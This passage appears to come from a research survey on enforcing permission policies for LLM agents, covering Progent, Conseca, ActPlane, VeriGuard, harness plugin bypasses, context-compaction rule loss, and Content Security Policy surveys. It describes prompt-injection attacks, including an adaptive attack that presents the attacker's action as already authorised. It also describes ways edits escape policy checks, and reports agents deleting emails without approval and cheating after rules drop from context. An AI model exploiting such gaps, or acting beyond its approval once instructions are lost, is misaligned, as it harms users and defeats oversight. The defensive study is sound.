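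The host can set Progent to refuse every expansion, accept every expansion, or ask a person. In the example, refusing them all would stop the user's task at the first email, while accepting them all would let a fooled model add the tool for sending email. A person has to decide whether the new permission serves the user's purpose. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the burden may be small. But Yan's participants often approved actions outside their task, and a request to add a tool may be harder to judge than a request to buy a lounge pass.

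The first policy also matters. If the model starts by permitting email to any address, Progent's guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval does not narrow that policy.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both ways of writing Progent's rules, because people make mistakes when writing them by hand and the security of the model's updates depends on careful prompting. The paper recommends having a separate model evaluate updates in isolation from the agent. This would make it harder for text in the agent's conversation to influence the decision, but the decision would still depend on how a model interprets the task.

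### A small replication of Progent

In Shi and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated part of the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that both ran the agent and wrote its policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three settings and ran everything three times. They also designed an adaptive attack, one made with knowledge of the defence. The attack presented the attacker's action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, so that the model updating the policy would permit it.

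| Setting | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, even when a weak model wrote the rules. The adaptive attack provides weaker evidence of Progent's protection. It was less effective than the standard attack on average, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction sound harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried only one adaptive design, which was not designed to achieve the attacker's goal through tools the policy already allowed. An attack that used those tools would test whether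 the rules were narrow enough.

Runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as runs without it, and average task completion fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. In the workspace setting, completion fell by half, although no attack had succeeded there without Progent. A stronger model might write more suitable policies, so that fewer tasks fail. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of enforcement, and they describe their results as preliminary.

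### How "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse

Errors in meaning are easier to see when a model translates a fixed sentence into code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested this by having Claude translate 372 access-control statements from ordinary English into Rego. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking permissions.

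One recurring error is to replace a particular person with everyone in the same role. Take the sentence "The assigned nurse may view the patient's record." A model might write:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "view"
    input.resource.type == "patient_record"
}
```

The first line refuses access unless a later rule grants it. The rule then grants access if all three conditions hold. But nothing in it checks whether this nurse is assigned to this patient. That would take another condition, such as:

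```
    input.resource.assigned_nurse == input.subject.id
```

| Who asks to view the record | Intended decision | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| The assigned nurse | Allow | Allow |
| A nurse from another ward | Refuse | Allow |
| A receptionist | Refuse | Refuse |

The code compiles because a rule that covers all nurses is valid Rego. It would also pass two basic tests, one with the assigned nurse and one with the receptionist. Only a test with a different nurse reveals the mistake, and whoever writes that test must have noticed the word "assigned". Fixing the rule also requires the hospital's software to include the assigned nurse's name in the policy inputs.

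With a single prompt, Claude produced code for only 77 of the 372 statements. Eight of those 77 were prohibitions, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy judged the code wrong for five of them (62.5%). With so few cases, the true error rate could be from about 25% to 90%.

The typical mistake was to write "default allow := false" without a rule that explicitly denied the action. The default refuses a request only if no other rule allows it. For example, a hospital may want to stop nurses from changing prescriptions, but if a rule lets all clinical staff change them, nurses can too, because no rule denies them permission.

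Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy built a longer process that splits each sentence into parts such as the person, action and condition, gives the model a list of permitted field names, and then tests the code. It got seven of the eight prohibitions right. It also kept ownership conditions, such as "their own records", in all five policies that needed one, while the single prompt kept them in two.

Across all 372 statements, the longer process produced code that passed every check for 50.3%, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Much of this gain came from attempting more statements. On the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the success rates were 90.9% and 74.0%. The checks include tests generated from the same extracted parts as the code, so if the process loses the word "assigned" when it extracts those parts, the tests may omit it too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that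 passing their checks does not prove that a policy means what its author intended, and they plan to separate test writing from policy writing.

### Reparo's independently generated tests

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the two jobs to different models. Its system writes access-control policies for existing software, where often nobody has put the full requirements in one place. It searches the software's code, comments and documentation for evidence of who should be allowed to do what.

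In a bookstore application, for instance, the documentation allows publishers to view their own books but does not define "own". The code records the publisher's username as the owner of each book. Together, they give a rule that a program can check. A comment elsewhere adds an exception for one named publisher and one book.

One model writes the policy from this evidence and repairs any errors that the policy language's own checking tool reports. A model from a different company then reads the same evidence and writes test requests, each with an expected decision. Mostofa and colleagues applied this method to 228 software projects that use one of three policy languages.

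| Policy language | Policies valid after repair | Decisions agreeing with the tests | Sampled tests that reviewers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

(The ranges cover different combinations of models.)

Almost every policy was valid, yet up to a quarter of the decisions in Rego disagreed with the tests. A checking tool can find a misspelled field or a comparison between a date and a name. It has no information about whether a publisher should see another publisher's book, so it can accept a rule that gives the wrong answer.

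Complexity probably explains much of the difference between the languages, since each extra condition is another chance to leave something out. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

The agreement figures don't measure accuracy directly. Some tests are wrong, as the reviewers' sample of 390 shows, so some disagreements come from errors in the tests. Agreement can also overstate accuracy, because both models read the same evidence and may misread it in the same way. When a policy and a test disagree, Reparo also has the test-writing model recheck the test, but it does not give tests that already agree the same check. Rechecking corrects real mistakes, but it can raise the agreement rate without finding errors that the two models share. Even with both test-writing models combined, the tests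 exercised only 71% to 83% of the generated rules, relations or lines, depending on the language and the policy model.

Human authors also make mistakes. Between 41% and 56% of the policies that developers had written for the same projects failed the checking tools, depending on the language. Not all of these failures were errors in the access rules. In one project, adding a missing configuration file made the policy valid.

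### Three other ways to divide the work

Progent's model reads new information and proposes policy changes as it goes. Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), limits what the policy writer can read. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits what the writer can change, and *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tries to prove that the resulting policy is correct.

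| Design | Who writes the policy | What the author reads | What ordinary software then ensures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A model separate from the agent, once per task | The user's request, tool documentation and context the developer trusts | Every action satisfies that task's policy |
| ActPlane | The agent, beneath rules loaded before it starts | The project and the current task | The agent cannot weaken the earlier rules |
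| VeriGuard | A model, before the agent runs | A security request and a description of the agent | The policy code satisfies a set of formal conditions |

### Conseca

Conseca's policy-writing model never sees incoming emails, web pages or other untrusted text, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the policy. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The model receives her request and the company's usernames and email addresses, then writes a policy that forbids deleting email and lets the agent send email from Alice to work.com addresses if the subject contains "urgent".

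The model also writes an explanation of each rule for people to read. According to the explanation of this rule, the recipient must be on the list of company users, but the rule accepts any address at the company's domain. The urgency condition is also weak, because it checks the subject line of the outgoing message, which the agent writes. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, or perhaps software, to check that the explanations match the rules.

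Conseca was tested on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 without a policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. A planted email contained instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This result is promising, but it comes from a small security test with only one planted email.

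Keeping untrusted text away from the model can prevent it from finding out which tools the agent needs, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests. Progent can read the email and propose expanding the policy, but someone then has to approve the expansion. Conseca relies on unverified judgements by the developer, who decides which information to trust, and by the model, which has to infer what the user would consider appropriate. Tsai and Bagdasarian make it optional for users to approve the policy before the task begins.

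### ActPlane

ActPlane lets the agent write rules because the agent often has facts that a distant administrator lacks. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents, and found that about 74% of the rules that software could check depended on something the rule did not specify, such as which command runs the project's tests.

The operating system's kernel enforces ActPlane's rules, so they also cover programs that the agent starts indirectly. Every process inherits its parent's rules and can add to them, but cannot remove or weaken them. A compromised agent can write useless rules for itself, but the inherited ones still apply, so Zheng and colleagues describe the agent's own rules only as "compliance assistance" and attribute the safety guarantees to the inherited rules.

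A model translated all 607 suitable instructions into rules that compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Compiling does not show that a rule enforces the original instruction, however. For example, one instruction requires the agent to run all of a project's tests before saving a new version of the code. The translated rule requires a successful test command since the last edit, but appears to accept a command that tests only one part of the project.

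Zheng and colleagues measured such errors on 38 of the rules, using a second model's translations and 190 simulated runs. ActPlane led to the correct outcome in 86 of 114 runs that broke a rule, and intervened wrongly in 18 of 76 that did not. Overly broad translations caused 17 of those 18, while overly narrow ones missed violations. The translating model then revised its rules once using feedback on the 28 missed cases, and ActPlane handled 26 of those cases correctly. The retest used the same cases, so it shows that the rules can be repaired but not that the revised rules would catch new violations.

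In a separate test of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, a model wrote a policy from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented 78 of these unsafe outcomes (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the 28 remaining unsafe outcomes to effects that ActPlane could not observe or did not aim to control, such as harmful chat messages and changes inside another service.

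A model wrote the policies in this test, but they still counted as inherited rules. ActPlane gives that status to any rule loaded before the agent starts, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone has reviewed it. The unverified judgement is therefore in the translation of these early rules. The agent cannot loosen them, so it cannot correct one that is too broad.

### VeriGuard

VeriGuard adds a mathematical proof. A user writes a security request, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". One call to a model writes a policy function in Python, and another writes conditions that the function must meet. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

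{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and the verifier tries again.

For the email request, the proof could establish that the function returns "deny" for every possible list of recipients that includes an outside address. But a model wrote both the function and the conditions from the same request. If it wrongly counts a contractor's domain as part of the company in both, the proof succeeds and the agent can email the contractor. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the proof is useful only if the user has checked that the conditions express what they meant. When no user is available, VeriGuard can have a model settle ambiguities by choosing the most plausible reading.

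A second unverified step happens each time the agent acts. The policy function needs a list of recipients, which a language model extracts from the agent's instructions, output and other available text. In one example from VeriGuard's prompts, the text gives an email address for Alex but only a name for Dona, yet the example output contains addresses for both. If the extracted address belongs to the company but the agent sends the message elsewhere, the verified function approves the wrong list. The model's input may also include material from an attacker, so prompt injection could reach this step. Reading the recipients directly from the tool call would avoid the problem for email, but some policies need facts that do not appear there.

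Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench with four models, and no attack succeeded. Every attack also failed when the researchers instead asked a model whether each action complied with the policy, but agents completed more tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% when the model judged each action directly.

When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success fell to zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark cannot show whether the proof stops further attacks. The proof can still rule out coding errors that the tests miss, provided that its conditions are right. The user must check those conditions by reviewing logical statements about code, and may have no more experience of writing policies than Yan's participants.

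## Tests of agent frameworks in operation

A correct policy protects an agent only while the harness consults it and supplies the facts needed to apply it. The harness can stop doing either during ordinary use, when an operator changes a setting or saves a permission, or when the harness summarises a long conversation. The system then no longer conforms to its pattern, even if every prescribed component is still installed and active.

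In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026), Xia, Lu and colleagues looked for such lapses in five released harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and Deep Agents. Their main sample was fourteen plugins by independent developers, eleven for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode. They read the source code of all fourteen and ran ten.

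### Three nested requirements

Xia and colleagues judged each arrangement against three requirements, from the weakest to the strictest:

- **No prohibited effect occurs.** It doesn't matter which component or person prevents it.
- **The policy decides before a covered action runs**, and the harness enforces its prohibitions. An action is covered if the deployment has put it under the policy. This requirement comes from the pattern itself and resembles Anderson's rule that the system must always invoke the reference monitor.
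- **The policy evaluates every proposed edit**, including those that the operator or another component rejects. An operator who is still calibrating a policy may want its verdict on all of them.

An arrangement can meet a weaker requirement and fail a stricter one:

| What happens to an edit | No prohibited effect | Policy decides first | Every edit evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator rejects it before the policy sees it | Met | Met | Broken |
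| It runs without a policy decision, but the policy would have allowed it | Met | Broken | Broken |
| It runs without a policy decision, and the policy prohibits it | Broken | Broken | Broken |

### How a mode switch bypassed the policy

DeepSeek Harness lets plugins register callbacks, functions that it runs before each tool call. By default, it runs them in registration order and stops when one returns an answer without passing the call on. The Governance plugin submits calls to a policy service. The Tool Approval plugin asks the operator, whose answer ends the chain. If Tool Approval runs first, the policy service never receives the edits that the operator decides on.

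The main test went as follows:

1. The researchers arranged the callbacks so that Governance came first. In observe mode, which is for calibration, the policy service evaluated the one edit that the agent proposed.
2. They switched Governance to enforce mode in the documented way. To apply the new setting, the harness discarded the running copy of the plugin and created another, whose callback joined the end of the list, behind Tool Approval.
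3. The agent proposed five more edits. Tool Approval put each one to the operator and ended the chain, so the policy service evaluated none of them.
4. The operator approved an edit that the policy prohibits, and the harness carried it out.

Turning enforcement on had removed the policy from the path of every edit, which broke all three requirements.

The researchers had to set up the favourable order in step 1 themselves. In all 24 unmodified starts for which they recorded the order, Tool Approval registered first, although the configuration file listed Governance first. The harness registers plugins as they finish loading, regardless of their order in the file. If an operator had started the agent in enforce mode without changing the order, therefore, no edits would have been evaluated either.

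Disabling and re-enabling Tool Approval moved its callback to the end, and the policy service then evaluated all five edits. The next mode switch reduced the number evaluated to zero again.

In these tests, a script supplied the model's responses. When five live models chose their own actions with Tool Approval in place, they made 28 reads and 28 edits. The policy service evaluated all of the reads but none of the edits.

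### How "always allow" exempted later edits

OpenCode has a built-in permission stage that decides whether to allow a request, refuse it or ask the operator. The Permission Reviewer plugin applies a policy at this stage, but only to requests that still need the operator's approval. It evaluated all five test edits at the start and again after a reload.

The operator then answered "always" to one request, and OpenCode saved a rule allowing edits to any file. The agent next proposed an edit that the policy prohibits. The saved rule already allowed the edit, so it took effect without Permission Reviewer examining it. This happened in all four runs. In two comparison runs where the operator answered "once", the plugin evaluated every later edit. Revoking the saved rule restored evaluation.

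Permission Reviewer worked as documented, reviewing only requests that would otherwise lead to a question. The mistake was relying on it to make the deployment's policy decisions for all edits. An operator who answers "always" probably wants fewer questions, and may not realise that the answer also switches off a separate check.

### Why settings and health checks missed the loss

In the DeepSeek Harness test, an operator inspecting the system would have found nothing wrong. Both plugins were active, the plugin manager gave no warning, and Governance still blocked a prohibited read. The final settings were the same as in runs where the policy service evaluated every edit. They recorded which plugins were on and in which mode, but not the order of the callbacks, which depended on the sequence of earlier operations.

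The problem also did not show in the finished work. In one test, a live model added a feature to a software project, and its code passed all 390 existing tests whether or not the policy took part. After the mode switch, the policy produced a decision for each of 44 covered attempts when it stayed in the path, but for none of 19 attempts when Tool Approval kept them from reaching it.

Xia and colleagues detected the loss by joining the records of each action across components. For the prohibited edit, they matched the proposed call with the operator's approval and the changed file, but found no decision in the policy service's log with the same session, tool and arguments.

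A missing entry might only mean that the log is incomplete, so the researchers also confirmed that they had the policy service's full log, that Governance came after Tool Approval in the callback list, and that the service was still issuing decisions on reads. When the records were inconclusive, they classed the requirement as "unsupported" instead of violated. The method needs enough detail to tell calls apart, and the researchers first validated it on runs in which no two calls shared the same session, tool and arguments.

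*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) found a related weakness in the records of a deployed agent that builds interactive pages. Some of the agent's automatic checks had to load the finished page, and the software skipped them if it classified the page as unsafe to probe. Across four sets of builds, which may overlap, it skipped these checks for 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones, and recorded each skip as a pass. The checks could therefore catch at most about 84% of the broken builds. Xu recommends recording separately whether each check found a problem, ran and found nothing, or did not run.

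### Which repairs held

Several changes to the DeepSeek Harness arrangement worked for one operation and failed for another. The table shows how many of the proposed edits the policy service evaluated.

| Arrangement | After a fresh start | After the mode switch |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and Tool Approval, unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Governance changes mode without being replaced | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
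| Governance repackaged so that it loads faster than Tool Approval | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Governance always registers at the front | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The harness asks the operator after all callbacks have run | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| AgentGuard, an approval plugin that passes calls on, replaces Tool Approval | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A developer who tested only the mode switch would have accepted the second arrangement, and one who tested only a fresh start would have accepted the third. Xia and colleagues advise operators to check that a covered edit still reaches the policy after a mode switch or a fresh start.

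The arrangements that worked also have limitations. Registering a plugin at the front of the chain might fail if another plugin does the same, but nobody tested this. Having the harness request approval last required a non-default read-only mode, in which the agent needs wider permission even for edits that the policy allows. AgentGuard passes a call on when it requests approval, but its code shows that its refusals end the chain, so the edits it refuses would not reach the policy.

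In another variant, the researchers placed the policy check after the whole callback chain. The check prevented every prohibited effect but evaluated only four of six edits, because the operator had already rejected the other two. This is enough for an operator who wants the policy to decide before anything runs, but an operator calibrating the policy would also need its decisions on the two rejected edits.

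The repairs for OpenCode differed in a similar way. A modified Permission Reviewer that also examined already-allowed requests evaluated all six edits proposed after the "always" answer, but it did not evaluate an edit that OpenCode's own configuration had blocked earlier. ACP, a published plugin that checks each call just before the tool runs, evaluated that edit too. However, when the policy's verdict was to ask the operator, ACP let the edit run without asking again. The researchers had to modify ACP to make it ask, so complete evaluation did not by itself ensure that every verdict took effect.

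In Claude Code, a plugin called Hookify kept checking shell commands after the operator had saved an allow rule, and it blocked a prohibited deletion.

An operator's refusal can also fail to stop an action. In Deep Agents, one form of review collects the operator's answers to several tool calls and records a refusal as a message. A later routing step reads the message and blocks the call. Some add-on code can send calls straight to the tools, skipping that step. In four of six tests of this direct route, a call ran without approval, three times before the operator was asked and once after the operator had refused. Reviewing each call at the moment it runs worked on every route tested.

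### Source labels lost after a reload or a summary

A policy that evaluates every edit can still produce the wrong result if it no longer has a record of where the agent's information came from. Airlock, a plugin for DeepSeek Harness, labels each source with a trust level. Xia and colleagues configured it to block edits while the conversation contains an untrusted source.

Airlock kept its labels in the memory of the running plugin. When the researchers changed only the location of its log file, the harness replaced the running copy, and the labels disappeared. Although the untrusted text was still in the conversation, the new copy treated the conversation as the user's own input and allowed an edit it should have refused. A second plugin, RiskProof, lost its record of an untrusted read in the same way when it switched from observe to enforce mode.

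Compaction caused a different fault. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the recent part word for word. Airlock blocked the edit if the untrusted source was in the older part, because the summary inherited the source's label, but allowed it if the source was in the recent part. The fault arose because the harness had renamed the fields that describe which part of the history it had replaced, and Airlock was still reading the old names.

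| Version of Airlock or substitute | Edit refused after compaction? | Edit refused after compaction and a reload? | Work with trusted sources still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Only if the source was in the summarised part | Not tested | Yes |
| Reads the new field names | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rebuilds its labels from the conversation history for each decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stores no labels and refuses any summary of unknown origin | Yes | Yes | No |

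Reading the new names corrected the fault in compaction, but the labels were still held in the plugin's memory and were lost at the next reload. Rebuilding the labels from the history solved both problems. This version failed 41 of Airlock's 390 existing tests because the simulated harness in those tests lacked a function that this version uses. The version without stored labels was secure only because it also refused all four legitimate edits.

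### What the choice of cases supports

Xia and colleagues deliberately chose harnesses and plugins that combine checks and store state in different ways. The study shows that these losses occur in released software, but it can't show how common they are. Most of the evidence on callback order comes from one pair of plugins, with a few substitutes. An approval plugin causes the loss only for the tools it covers, and only when it runs before the policy.

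The exact results also depend on the release tested. The versions of DeepSeek Harness were developer previews, and a later release could fix the order of callbacks or rename its fields again. In the versions tested, the fault at startup appeared in all 32 starts that the researchers ran using only the public controls, with none of their own code inside the harness.

The researchers wrote several of the successful repairs themselves, including the front registration and the rebuilt labels. These show that a repair is possible, but an operator cannot simply install them. AgentGuard, ACP, Hookify and the harness's own approval question already existed.

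The researchers also chose some of the requirements. An operator may not need a policy verdict on edits that a person rejects, or may not expect RiskProof to remember what the agent read in observe mode. Different requirements would change the test verdicts on these points, but prohibited edits would still have run after the mode switch and after the "always" answer.

### Rules that drop out of the model's context

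Many hosts also state rules in the text that the model reads, such as an instruction not to delete files without approval. The harness rebuilds this text for each decision and may shorten it to fit, so a rule can disappear or become weaker. For example, "Delete only if verification succeeds" might become "clean up when appropriate", which no longer requires verification.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, tested this by replaying recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, while varying how crowded the context was. The measure of crowding was

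ρ = tokens of ordinary content ÷ tokens of space available for it,

so at ρ = 1 the content exactly fills the space. The table shows how often the policy text survived intact.

| Framework and method of shortening | Where the policy was stored | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | System message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
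| AutoGen, keeps the beginning and end | Ordinary history | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, drops older messages | Protected message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops older messages | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarises | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The outcome depended on where the host stored the rule. But in the original recordings ρ never exceeded 0.113, and Santos-Grueiro inserted the policies into the ordinary history for the test. The percentages describe how the frameworks behave under pressure and can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents lose a rule.

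Even when policy text is protected, some rules can be left out if there is too much of it. In 25 of 48 overload tests, a system meant to repeat every applicable rule word for word went ahead with some rules missing. When it first checked that the full set would fit before calling the model, the system stopped in those 25 cases. This leaves the user's task unfinished but prevents the agent from acting on an incomplete policy.

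Frontier models lose rules in the same way when they write their own summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents in OpenCode long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule does not return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although both were explicitly prompted to include constraints.

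In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries omitted 6.2% of the user's feature requirements but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a feature requirement from the files it has been working on, but an instruction not to touch something usually exists only in the conversation.

### When a missing rule changes behaviour

Losing a rule does not always lead to a violation. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 tests with live models, and the models never proposed a prohibited action. But only 20 of those tests had a missing or altered policy, and even if the tests were independent, a true violation rate of up to about 14% could plausibly produce no violations in 20 tests. The requests were also neutral, and the tool descriptions still hinted at the rules. In tests by Salle and colleagues, lost rules could not explain why cheating started, because it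 began before the first summary.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a much larger effect when requests directly called for a prohibited action, such as emailing an outside lawyer when the rules allow only internal mail. Seven models never violated a rule that was in their context, but after one compaction they violated it in 30% of tests. Chen examined 81 tests more closely and found no violations in the 18 where the rule had survived, and violations in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Violations rose most for rules particular to an organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against things like disclosing personal data, which models often refuse to do anyway.

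The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 violated the organisational rules in 7% of tests when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment based on a real incident. Summer Yue, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval, and the instruction was lost during compaction. The experiment gave an agent a similar instruction in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary produced by compaction omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30.

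Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Chen brought violations back to zero in the same tests with software that copies the rules word for word into the context after every compaction. Both methods still depend on the model following the text.

### Accepting changes to rules and components

When an operator lets a plugin or a remote service answer permission requests, an "always allow" reply also lets that party change the policy. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) prove that software that does not record who wrote each rule can safely accept only changes that keep every currently denied action denied. They also prove that software with such records can let each party lift restrictions that it alone imposed.

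Changes to other parts of the harness can interact too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools (*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, 2026). In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

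The researchers selected pairs of updates that were safe and useful separately, then applied both. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs led to a safety violation. On Agent Security Bench, which covers a much broader range of tasks, 19 of 1,243 pairs did. Testing every pair would still miss some violations, because in 15 of 138 sets of three updates on AgentDojo, the violation appeared only when all three were present.

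The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. With n versions of each of three components, there are 3n² pairs and n³ sets of three, or 1,300 combinations when n is 10. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. On three benchmarks, the monitor examined between 20% and 34% of candidate actions, and the remaining failure rate was at most 1.27%.

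## Permissions in the field: surveys and incident reports

Xia and colleagues showed how a harness can stop consulting a policy, but they set up the deployments themselves. Agents are too new to have a long record of the policies that hosts write without researchers involved. Websites, company firewalls and phone apps have had such rules for much longer, and researchers have collected many of them. Most of the rules collected were much looser than necessary, even though the software enforcing them worked.

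### Content Security Policy

If an online shop displays customer reviews without sanitizing them properly, a script inside one review may run in every visitor's browser with the shop's permissions. Security researchers call this cross-site scripting. It resembles prompt injection because in both cases text from a stranger arrives through a trusted channel and the software acts on it.

Content Security Policy is a browser mechanism that limits the damage. The site sends a policy with each page, listing where scripts may come from, and the browser refuses to run any others. The site's owner writes the list, for example:

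```
script-src 'self' cdn.example.org; object-src 'none'
```

This policy allows scripts from the site itself and from one other domain. The second rule blocks plug-ins, which can also run scripts.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, extracted every Content Security Policy (CSP) from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. They found 26,011 distinct policies across roughly 1.7 million hosts. An attacker could bypass 94.72% of them. Some of these policies only logged violations or had nothing to do with scripts, but the share was almost the same (94.68%) among the 22,425 that enforced a rule on scripts.

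The result was worse when counted by host. Of the hosts with a policy, 99.34% got no protection against cross-site scripting. The two figures differ because many hosts share a policy. About a million of the hostnames belonged to five e-commerce applications, which used only a few policies between them.

In all these cases the browser would have enforced the policy as written. The rules themselves were faulty, and many policies had more than one fault.

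| Fault | Share of the 22,425 script policies |
|---|---|
| Allows any script written directly into the page | 87.63% |
| Allows a domain with contents that an attacker can use to run a script | 79.17% |
| Allows scripts from any address | 21.48% |
| Has no rule for plug-ins | 9.4% |

The first fault comes from the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which effectively switches the protection off. Site owners understandably used it because many sites have their own scripts written into their pages, and without the keyword the browser blocks those too until somebody rewrites the site.

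The second fault, which is harder to see, is allowing a domain that hosts content an attacker can use to run scripts. Some domains have addresses that build a script partly from the visitor's request, and others host a library that treats text on the page as code. Neither is a security flaw in itself, so the company running the domain has no reason to remove it, but a site that allows the domain allows everything on it. Of the 15 domains that policies listed most often, 14 hosted such content. Even among the 2,437 strictest policies, which had neither `unsafe-inline` nor a general wildcard, Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 51.05%.

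The list of commands or tools that an agent's host permits has the same problem. Whoever writes the list has one use in mind for each entry, but the entry permits every use.

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can keep a list of domains secure for a complex site, and recommended approving individual scripts instead. For each page, the site generates a random one-time value, called a nonce, and puts it both in the policy and on its own scripts. An attacker who can't guess the nonce can't get a script to run.

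### Ten years later

Adoption has grown, but the rules have improved less. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, found a Content Security Policy on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. About 20% of sites used nonces and 92% still had `unsafe-inline`, apparently counting only sites whose policy has a script rule. In the 2016 study, fewer than 1% of script rules used a nonce.

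The 92% somewhat overstates the problem, because browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some policies that also contain stronger settings such as a nonce. But even if every site with a nonce also had `unsafe-inline`, at least 72% would have `unsafe-inline` and no nonce.

Report URI, a web-security company, gives a much lower figure in *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026). It found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8% of the 170,057 policies it examined in June 2026. The figure is probably lower because Report URI counted every policy, including the many that do not restrict scripts. HTTP Archive found that policies were most often used to upgrade connections to encrypted ones and to stop other sites from embedding the page. A host can therefore truthfully report having a Content Security Policy that was never meant to block untrusted scripts.

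Good rules can also become unsafe over time. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains. They found that attackers could use expired or mistyped domains to get around even secure-looking lists of trusted domains. If a listed domain expires and a stranger registers it, the unchanged policy now allows the stranger's content.

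None of these figures is a measure of harm. Such a policy is a second line of defence, so a weak one matters only if the site also has a flaw that lets attackers insert scripts. But the 2016 tests were automated and covered only some of the known bypasses, so the true share of weak policies was probably higher.

### Firewall rules

A firewall controls which network traffic may enter or leave an organisation, following rules that an administrator writes. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) checked 84 rule sets, collected from companies between 2003 and 2005, for 36 kinds of error. In 42% of the rule sets, the firewall let in Microsoft file-sharing and related services, which internet worms of the time used to spread. Over 60% contained a rule that allowed some machines to reach any destination using any service.

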